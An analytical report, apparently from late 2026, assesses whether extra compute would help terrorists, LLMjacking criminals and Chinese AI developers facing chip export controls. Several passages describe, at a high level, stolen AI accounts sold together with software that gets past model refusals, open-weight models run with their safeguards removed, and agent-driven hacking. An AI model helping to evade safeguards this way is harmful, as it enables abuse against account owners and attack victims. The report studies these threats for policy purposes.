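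Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a study published by the Center for a New American Security in 2011. They found that the cult's hierarchy made weapons programmes easy to start and fund but distorted how they developed and how leaders judged them. The cult struggled to obtain suitable material, produce it and spread it. Because the work had to stay secret, the cult couldn't ask outside specialists what was going wrong. At late-2026 rents, $1 billion would pay for more than 300 million GPU-hours, but more computing power would not have given the cult the materials or practice it needed.

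A chatbot might have privately supplied some of the missing advice. Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much such help benefits beginners. The first, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, which attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

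The AI group tended to get further through the procedures, so the help had some value. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The researchers suggest that much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing and find hard to put into words. A video can show what healthy cells look like under a microscope better than a paragraph of text can.

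AI helped novices more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written questions to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and coding tasks to 47 people with some scientific training. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Although the samples were small, the gap between the two studies makes sense, because AI can replace much of the knowledge a person would otherwise look up but much less of their manual skill.

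The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and those available in late 2026 are far more capable. They may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph or coaching someone through a procedure. If so, the skill barrier is lower than the trial suggests. But a beginner would get that help by switching to a better model, and each conversation would still cost only pennies.

An attacker with expert coaching still needs materials, equipment, a safe place to work and enough time to fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. Most groups don't try. According to CSIS, they usually want political results and don't want to infect their supporters. CSIS is more concerned about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake.

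### Models that don't fit on a home computer

The largest open-weight models are harder for a terrorist to run privately. Renting enough hardware for Kimi K3 costs at least $40,000 a month, several times the budget of a typical plot. For these models, compute looks like an obstacle, and a free server would help a terrorist.

A group can rent a server by the hour instead of buying one. A day on a large enough server costs about $1,400, which a cell with $10,000 could afford. The cell would also need someone able to set up the server, a copy of the model that still worked properly without its safeguards, and a provider that didn't question what the server was for. Removing safeguards can damage a model's other abilities. For a conventional attack, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model's extra knowledge may add little to what a much smaller model offers.

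A hosting service could remove most of these difficulties. If a company in a permissive country ran a stripped copy of K3 and sold access to it, its customers would need neither hardware nor technical skill, and they would share the cost of the server. The host, probably a business or criminal enterprise with steady income, would need the compute. A terrorist's access would depend on whether such a service existed and was safe to use.

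### Training a biological model

Training a DNA model like Evo 2 costs $200,000 to $5 million, which almost no terrorist cell could pay. But more compute would help only a group that already has everything else it needs.

Most terrorist groups and lone attackers would have no reason to train a model, since they can download a published one. The strongest reason to train a new one would be that the published models lack some dangerous ability, perhaps because their developers left certain data out. A group would then need that data, people who know how to train models on it, and biologists who can tell which results are useful. Even then, it would only have a design on a computer. It would still have to make the weapon and find out whether it worked, with all the laboratory problems that defeated Aum Shinrikyo.

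Aum's reported fortune would pay for the larger Evo 2 training run 200 times over, so identity checks and a lack of expertise would be more likely than the cost to stop a group that rich. Most cells could not afford the training, but they would also lack the biologists and the laboratory needed to make a weapon, so free chips would not be enough.

A lack of compute could hold back a skilled scientist who has a laboratory and knows how to train models but has no money. Such people exist, and their applications to a public compute programme might not look suspicious. However, they are rare among terrorists, and they may not need a new model. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before any trial, and independent scientists later questioned how conclusive the laboratory evidence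 was. If the FBI was right, he already had the skill, the materials and a legitimate reason to be in the laboratory.

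## Why do criminals steal compute if they can rent it?

Most criminals who use AI want money, and the costs in the last two sections are small compared with what a successful fraud brings in. A rented H100 costs about $3 an hour, and ten second-hand chips can run a whole email campaign. Yet a market in stolen access to AI models has grown since 2024. Much of what it sells is something that chip rental companies don't offer, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that criminals are short of compute.

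### The market in stolen access

The security company Sysdig reported the practice in May 2024 and called it LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described intruders who used stolen logins to look for access to ten AI services. They tested what each account could do without asking the models any real questions. Brucato also found signs of software for sharing such accounts, and concluded that the intruders meant to sell access to other criminals while the account owners paid.

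Trade publications such as MSSP Alert have repeated Brucato's figure for the possible cost to a victim, more than $46,000 a day. Brucato calculated this as a worst case and did not observe it. It assumes that the thief uses an account's full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute, in four regions, around the clock, at an average of $16 per million tokens:

0.5 million × 4 × 60 × 24 × $16 per million = $46,080

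Sysdig later found real usage that was lower but still heavy. It came from a relay, a server that passes customers' requests through a pool of accounts, many of them probably stolen. According to Information Security Buzz, the relay had handled more than 2 billion tokens in four and a half days, worth nearly $50,000 at official prices. That is about $11,000 a day. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* described a shop that sold 30 days on a relay for $30. At that price, a relay as busy as the first would need about 11,000 subscribers to cover its costs, so the business is viable only if someone else pays for the usage.

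By the winter of 2025–26 the trade had become more organised. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) described a supply chain with separate parts for finding AI systems to exploit, testing them and selling the access. The shop that sold the access offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the official price, and advertised on Discord and Telegram.

Pillar Security, Cohen and Fogel's employer, set up decoy systems that recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Because the targets were decoys, the count is evidence of steady interest but doesn't measure how much compute the thieves obtained. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a different group, which seemed more interested in companies' internal systems than in free AI. Pillar and Sysdig both sell protection against this kind of theft, so they have a reason to stress how common it is.

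### What the buyers want

The security firms see traffic and price lists but rarely meet the customers, so nobody can say what share of customers has each motive. There is some evidence for four motives.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some thieves wanted free AI for their own use. A light user would save little, since a 50% discount on a long session with Kimi K3 is worth only 30 cents. The saving matters much more for heavy automated use. By the estimate in section 2, a hundred hacking agents running for a week cost up to $90,000 at Moonshot's prices, so the same discount would save up to $45,000.

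The size of the saving suggests that a case from June 2026 was not this kind of theft, although it looks like it. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone who used another party's model server without permission to run an automated hacking tool. The tool examined a target, looked for known weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and chose the next step, using the model to make the decisions. Clark argues that the server was attractive because it was free and had no usage limit, which matters for a tool that makes hundreds of requests per attack.

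The user could have rented the same computing power for very little. The sessions lasted about 15 hours in total, and three of the four open models the tool requested have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A gaming card that rents for 48 cents an hour can run models of that size, so the theft saved about $7. The fourth model has 70 billion parameters, and running it on a rented H100 for 15 hours would have cost about $45. Clark found only private practice targets and could not tell whether the user meant to attack anyone.

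Others may want to avoid being identified. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described tools that open accounts automatically and spread one user's requests across many of them. This makes it harder for the provider to connect the requests, and the user loses little if the provider bans one account. Google says both criminals and state-backed groups do this, but the groups it names as using these tools are linked to China, and it doesn't say how many criminals are involved.

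Stolen access does not always hide the user well. The shop that Cohen and Fogel found took PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, so at least some customers were apparently willing to leave a payment record. The person in Clark's case exposed more, because Sysdig could observe the server and captured the tool's complete instructions and the addresses of the home internet connections behind it. That person would probably have revealed less by renting a machine.

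A third group wants closed models they aren't allowed to use. Sysdig found sellers offering access to users AI companies had banned and to customers in sanctioned countries. Their motives aren't always sinister. iTWire's *The rise of LLMjacking* mentions a Russian who used a stolen Amazon cloud account to reach Claude for a university project, and other users who wanted sexually explicit role-play.

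A stolen account gets round a ban or a country restriction, but the model can still refuse a request, so some sellers also offer ways to get past refusals. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer logins to sell access to its AI services, together with software for evading the safeguards. Customers had used it to make offensive images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Renting chips is no substitute for a stolen account, because the renter can't run closed models such as Claude on them.

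Finally, the sellers steal access to resell it. They could rent chips, host an open model and charge for it legally, but they would then have to pay for the chips and compete with Moonshot on price. With stolen accounts, they can undercut legal providers and still make a profit. Buyers no longer need any technical skill (Morin 2026, *LLMjacking*), which probably increases demand.

Only the first of these motives comes from a shortage of money, and none comes from a shortage of chips for sale. Free GPU-hours would help the heavy user who wants a lower bill, but not the Russian student.

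### Mining on free accounts

Morin calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining", but illicit cryptomining depends on compute in a much simpler way. People can earn some cryptocurrencies by doing calculations that keep the currency's records secure, and a miner who runs more chips earns more coins. Unlike a fraudster, the miner doesn't need to find a victim who will believe a story, and needs little skill once the software is running. Compute is therefore always what limits the miner's earnings, so any free chip-hour adds to profit.

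If a chip rents for $3 an hour and earns 10 cents an hour mining cryptocurrency, a miner who rented it would lose $2.90 an hour, so nobody would. With 1,000 free hours on the same chip, the miner would make $100, and whoever provided the hours would lose $3,000. This is why miners look for computers that someone else pays for, and why intruders have broken into academic supercomputers.

Real cases are about as wasteful as the example. Sysdig's 2022 threat report covers TeamTNT, a group that mined about $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency on hijacked machines. This cost the victims about $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the group made.

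Commercial free tiers attract miners for the same reason. In October 2022 Sysdig described an operation it named Purpleurchin, which had opened more than 30 accounts at GitHub, about 2,000 at Heroku and about 900 at Buddy. All three companies let software developers run small programs for free. Sysdig estimated that mining one coin of the cryptocurrency Monero this way, then worth about $150, would cost the providers more than $100,000. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, reported in January 2023 that the same group had created more than 130,000 accounts across cloud platforms.

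These accounts mostly gave access to ordinary processors, not AI chips, and each was worth almost nothing. The group made money by automating the sign-ups. Providers responded by making each additional account harder to get or less useful:

- GitHub began in April 2021 to require a project's maintainers to approve automated jobs from first-time contributors.
- GitLab started asking new free users for a payment card in May 2021.
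- Docker withdrew its free automated build service in June 2021.
- Heroku, which said that its staff were spending an "extraordinary" amount of effort on fraud and abuse, closed its free plans altogether in November 2022.

These changes also hurt honest users. Students without a payment card lost access at GitLab, and everyone on Heroku's free plan had to pay or leave.

AI companies now face a version of the same problem. Google reports that attackers fund some of their work by abusing free trials and replacing each account when it runs out, but gives no figures. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to limit sign-ups that use disposable email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The advice is for companies that AI agents might attack, but it would also suit any scheme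 that gives away compute.

### Will large teams of agents run short?

Apart from mining, criminals' uses of compute so far need little of it. That could change if they begin to run thousands of agents, and they have already started using agents in teams. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a model.) The hacking tools direct a team of agents and were designed for companies to test their own defences.

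An attacker who can download a good enough model doesn't depend on the market for stolen access. The research firm Infrawatch has found such tools running on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine, although some of these machines probably belong to legitimate testers.

Break-ins can be very cheap. Johnson also quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who described a hacker attacking a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The hacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. By the estimates in section 2, an agent costs about 60 cents an hour on rented chips that stay busy, or a little over $5 an hour at Moonshot's prices, so 90 minutes would cost between 90 cents and $8.

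At that speed, 1,000 agents could make nearly six million attempts a year, roughly one for every US business with employees. This would cost $5 million a year on rented chips, or $47 million through Moonshot. Difficult targets would take longer, but a gang attacking easy ones might run out of suitable victims before it ran out of affordable compute. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new. Each organisation that fixes these weaknesses leaves fewer easy targets.

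Successful break-ins also create work for people. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) carried a Reuters survey of 16 firms, most of which reported large increases in October, often of between 30 and 100%. The head of Sygnia, one of the firms, described an American company that tried to pay a ransomware gang, which extorts money by disabling a victim's computers or threatening to publish its data. The gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." The gang was short of staff, and more GPU-hours would have increased the number of victims waiting for it to respond.

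That is one anecdote, but other survey answers also suggest that more attacks don't necessarily mean more serious harm. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents in October than a year earlier, while the number of severe ones stayed level. Two other firms, Sophos and Huntress, saw no increase in incidents.

Cost could still be a reason to steal compute, because it grows with the number of agents. Running 100,000 agents would cost half a billion dollars a year, which no single gang could easily pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put all ransomware payments worldwide in 2024 at about $814 million, though criminals also have other income.

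Models can negotiate with victims, translate messages and sort through stolen files, so agents may also take over the work that now keeps the gangs busy. If skill and staff stop being scarce, compute would be one of the few inputs a gang still has to pay for, and extra chips would let it commit more crimes. In one analysis, Anthropic expects the software built around a model to become what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. Such software is easy to copy once written, so it would not stay scarce for long.

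Compute could matter sooner in the search for unknown flaws. An attacker exploiting a known weakness needs to succeed only once per victim, but the search for new ones can continue indefinitely, and each extra hour gives another chance of finding one. In 2025 the NCSC expected AI's most important effect on hacking to come from this kind of research. Google has since reported a criminal group that it believes used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw and planned to use it against many victims at once. Success also depends on the quality of the model, and the best open models are about half a year behind the best closed ones.

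Current evidence supports the sceptics on ordinary break-ins by gangs running up to a few thousand agents. Cheaper compute would most clearly change which victims gangs choose. If an attempt costs between 90 cents and $8 and one in a thousand leads to a payment, each paying victim costs the gang between $900 and $8,000 in compute. At those prices, a small shop that would pay only $500 isn't worth attacking, but it would be if compute were free and an agent also handled the negotiation.

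## How far do chip controls hold back Chinese AI developers?

Chinese AI companies need far more compute than any criminal gang because they train models to compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, test new methods and serve millions of users. Since October 2022, the US government has used export controls to stop them from getting the best chips for this work. Several Chinese companies have released strong models anyway, and people disagree about whether that means the controls failed.

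### From the A100 to the H200

The first rule covered any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire (2025) wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the aim was to stop China from gathering enough chips to develop or run AI at scale. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China that fell just within the limits, and the US government tightened the limits in October 2023. The US and its allies also restrict sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips. Chinese designers are not allowed to have their AI chips made at TSMC, the leading manufacturer, so they depend on factories in China with older equipment.

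US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both score about 15,800, though the H200 has more and faster memory. The H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell in China before December 2025, scores less than a sixth of that.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 rule, the government reviews licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on shipments to China and Macau of half the volume that goes to American customers, testing by a third party in the US, and a 25% tariff on chips that enter the US on their way to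 China.

By then, Beijing had become the bigger obstacle. *Nvidia cracks Beijing's nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026) reported in March that Chinese hesitation, rather than American licensing, had been the main barrier to shipments. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026). One source said the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

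The Chinese government wants companies to buy domestic chips. It also reportedly worries that H200s could contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they pass through US territory on the way to China (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Pride may also have played a part. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that senior officials took offence when the US commerce secretary spoke of selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product. One vice-premier had called companies traitors for refusing Chinese chips.

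The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. But each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without saying why or for how long.

### How many chips China has

Legal imports of the H200 were far below what the licences allowed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each cost about $27,000, that is around 90,000 chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Those 600,000 would cost about $16 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Either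 Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sold, or the count is too high.

Smugglers have probably brought in more. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Juniewicz estimates that chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At a server cost of roughly $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would cover about 80,000 chips, so most of the 660,000 must have come by other routes or been estimated from other evidence.

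China's own chips come mainly from Huawei. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to 400,000, the highest figure given by people who knew Huawei's plans. To avoid underestimating Huawei, McGuire also calculated an aggressive case in which it makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would have only about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia is also making more chips and is improving them faster than Huawei is.

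Huawei has done better than most analysts expected. The Wall Street Journal's sources put its 2026 output at about 1.5 million chips, twice as many as in 2025. If so, its 2025 output was close to McGuire's aggressive case. But McGuire's conclusion still holds. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

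The 2028 figure depends on memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data, and since December 2024 the US has restricted its export. In 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte:

11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much compute. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China can make, it would still produce only about 11% as much.

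These routes add up to a small share of the world's compute, though the estimates count different things. (An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing power equal to one H100.)

| What the estimate covers | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | under 4% of Nvidia's | Epoch AI |
| Compute in China, acquired since 2022 | about 10% of the world total (US: 72%) | Epoch AI |
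| China's compute in 2025 | 14% of the US total | Bernstein, via United Daily News |

Two further estimates show how much the result depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world total. That figure includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

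The Substrate estimated that China acquired about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. A B300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so that is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's planned 1.5 million chips would account for nearly all of these if each were half as fast as an H100. Since China also imported and smuggled chips, Huawei has probably delivered fewer than planned, or The Substrate's estimate is somewhat low.

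Bernstein's 14% figure and Epoch AI's shares both imply that the US has about seven times as much compute as China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China will own less than a twentieth as much compute as the US in 2026, though renting could increase China's supply by more than 60%. Of the Chinese data centres on Huawei chips whose size Epoch AI has estimated, the biggest is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It provides about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*), which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

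### What the developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. McGuire points out that DeepSeek repeated the complaint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Liang was more optimistic in 2026, when he told investors, according to United Daily News, that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones and that their hardware and software were fine. He said the one problem was that factories could not make enough of them, and he expected this shortage to remain the main constraint until 2028 and to ease within about five years.

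Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap with the US might be widening, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. At the same conference, Justin Lin, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources." He put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

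These people have some incentive to blame chips rather than their own mistakes when their models are behind, but their companies' behaviour supports their claims. While developing its new flagship in 2025, DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, found the results unacceptable and went back to Nvidia chips for part of the training. Tang has since become more optimistic. In June, after Zhipu released GLM-5.2, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, and Tang replied that it would happen sooner.

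### Training, experimenting and serving users

**Pretraining.** China as a whole has enough chips for a frontier run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s, so on paper Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could finish one in about five weeks. In practice it would take longer. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C, which Horinger uses, delivers 60% of an H100's performance. Its software is also weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training.

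Individual developers have trained on much less than this. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, took about 6.6 × 10^25, or 16 times as much. The largest Chinese run in the same data, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-5's. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max figures speculative, so the ratios could easily be off by a factor of two.

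Training on Chinese chips alone may be getting easier. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is technically plausible. Zhipu has trained an image generator using only Huawei chips.

The chip shortage probably does the most harm to experiments. Final training runs use only about a tenth to a quarter of research compute (see section 2). A company short of chips will protect its final run and its paying customers, and cut experiments instead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, adds that researchers at Chinese companies are less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to lure Chinese scientists back from the US.

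Progress also depends less on pretraining than it used to. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. A developer with just enough chips for one pretraining run can therefore still have far too few to compete.

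**Serving users.** Huawei's chips are better suited to inference than to pretraining. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for them, and Alibaba and Tencent were offering V4 to customers within hours of its release in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Demand then pushed up the price of Huawei's 950PR by about 20%, so these chips are scarce too, but each Huawei chip used for inference may free an Nvidia chip for training.

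Open weights also reduce the number of chips Chinese developers need to serve users. When a European company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot gains a user without needing another chip, though it may earn nothing from that user.

### Three per cent or eight months

Estimates of how far behind Chinese models are vary a lot. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind. In October, according to Inc. Russia, Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in benchmark scores at about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year.

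The results differ partly because the tests do. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 and American models tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, including some that developers had never seen. It then estimated each model's ability with a method that psychologists use for exams:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with earlier American models and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months before it. CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, from all the models' results on all the tasks. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the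 time.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, an article from The Economist, describes a similar pattern across Chinese models. The Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle found them four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may be training on questions like the published ones, possibly without meaning to. Percentage scores can also understate the gap, because when the best models solve nearly everything in a test, a much weaker one can be only a few points behind.

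Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by September (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). In November its successor, K3.1 Pro, was the highest-scoring Chinese model with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

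In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By autumn, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

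The best Chinese models seem to be roughly six to nine months behind the best publicly available American ones. Epoch AI calculated an average gap of seven months for 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the best models in each country's laboratories could be larger.

This is a smaller gap than one might expect from the difference in compute. McGuire reports that the compute in leading training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and if better algorithms also halve the operations needed every nine months, effective compute grows by:

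4.2 × 2^(12/9) ≈ 10.6 times a year

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would therefore be about a year behind. The growth rates are rough, and the algorithm figure comes from image recognition. Still, Chinese developers seem to have closed several months of that gap, which fits the estimate in section 2 that borrowing from American developers halves it.

### Did the controls backfire?

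The case that the controls failed looked strongest in July, when Kimi K3 was released. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models at one kind of coding and cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship. Critics of the controls also argue that the scarcity of chips made Chinese developers better engineers. DeepSeek keeps publishing ways to train larger models on fewer chips and run them with less memory, and some Western researchers have adopted its techniques.

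A second complaint is that the controls created a competitor. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips. By May its chief executive put the share at zero. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026. In *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Hugging Face describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and are starting to train them, and suggests that the centre of AI development could eventually move to China.

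Supporters of the controls reply that an efficient developer would have done more with more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones on benchmarks that year, but argued that the larger American stock of chips would matter more, because a country needs compute to use AI throughout its economy as well as to train it. Efficient methods don't remove that advantage, because once DeepSeek publishes a technique, a company with ten times the chips can use it too.

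Supporters of the controls have the stronger argument about efficiency. DeepSeek named compute as its main limit and went back to Nvidia's chips, which it would have had little reason to do if scarcity helped more than it hurt. Scarcity may have made researchers more inventive, but the measured gap suggests that this made up for only part of the shortage.

The complaint that chip controls help Huawei is harder to dismiss, because the controls guarantee it customers whose money helps pay for new factories. But at present Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers. Its output depends on the supply of memory chips and on factories that lack the most advanced equipment, so extra demand mostly raises prices. Chinese manufacturers plan to increase their output of advanced wafers more than fifteenfold by 2030. If they succeed, the controls may have hastened the growth of a rival that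 will matter in the 2030s.

The events of 2026 also weaken the argument that lifting the controls would keep China dependent on Nvidia. The US offered a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20, and Beijing kept most of these chips out. In December 2025, McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing weaker Nvidia chips as a bargaining tactic to get better ones. Almost a year after the US offered better ones, that looks less likely. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now in return for a domestic industry, though critics can fairly say that the controls led it to avoid relying on American suppliers.

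### Who is short, and by how much

Chinese developers are short of computing power partly because they have less money. UBS estimated that China's internet leaders invested about $57 billion in 2025, a tenth as much as their American peers. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. McGuire argues that investment is low because there are too few chips to buy. That is probably true of Alibaba and Tencent, which could afford more. It is less convincing for start-ups, which would struggle to pay for as much compute as their American rivals even without the controls.

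Chip controls do little to hinder companies that fine-tune existing models or build products on them, because a few dozen chips are enough and Chinese-made ones will often do. The large internet groups can train competitive models, but they use so many chips to serve customers that they have too few left for research. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek also lack large clusters of good training chips, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases since the US government began to block Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

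A training run of GPT-5's estimated size would take about 47 million GPU-hours on H100s, compared with 3 million for Kimi K2 Thinking. If experiments bring the total to between four and ten times the final run, a start-up working at that scale would need 190 to 470 million GPU-hours, or 21,000 to 54,000 H100s running for a year. At $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost $560 million to $1.4 billion. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, they could supply at least eleven such companies.

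## Can Chinese developers rent abroad what they cannot import?

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could mostly rent abroad what they could not import. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy the same chips and rent them to that company over a network. King projected that renting could add more than 60% to China's compute in 2026. Since 19 November, the US government has required licences for the larger rental arrangements, and people close to two leading Chinese developers expect delays to those developers' next models.

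### Why the controls left out renting

US export controls apply when someone ships or transmits goods, software or technology. When an engineer in Beijing trains a model on chips in Malaysia, only data crosses the border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, used to advise cloud companies that renting out chips this way was outside its rules. The law firm WilmerHale quotes BIS's reason in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026): the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

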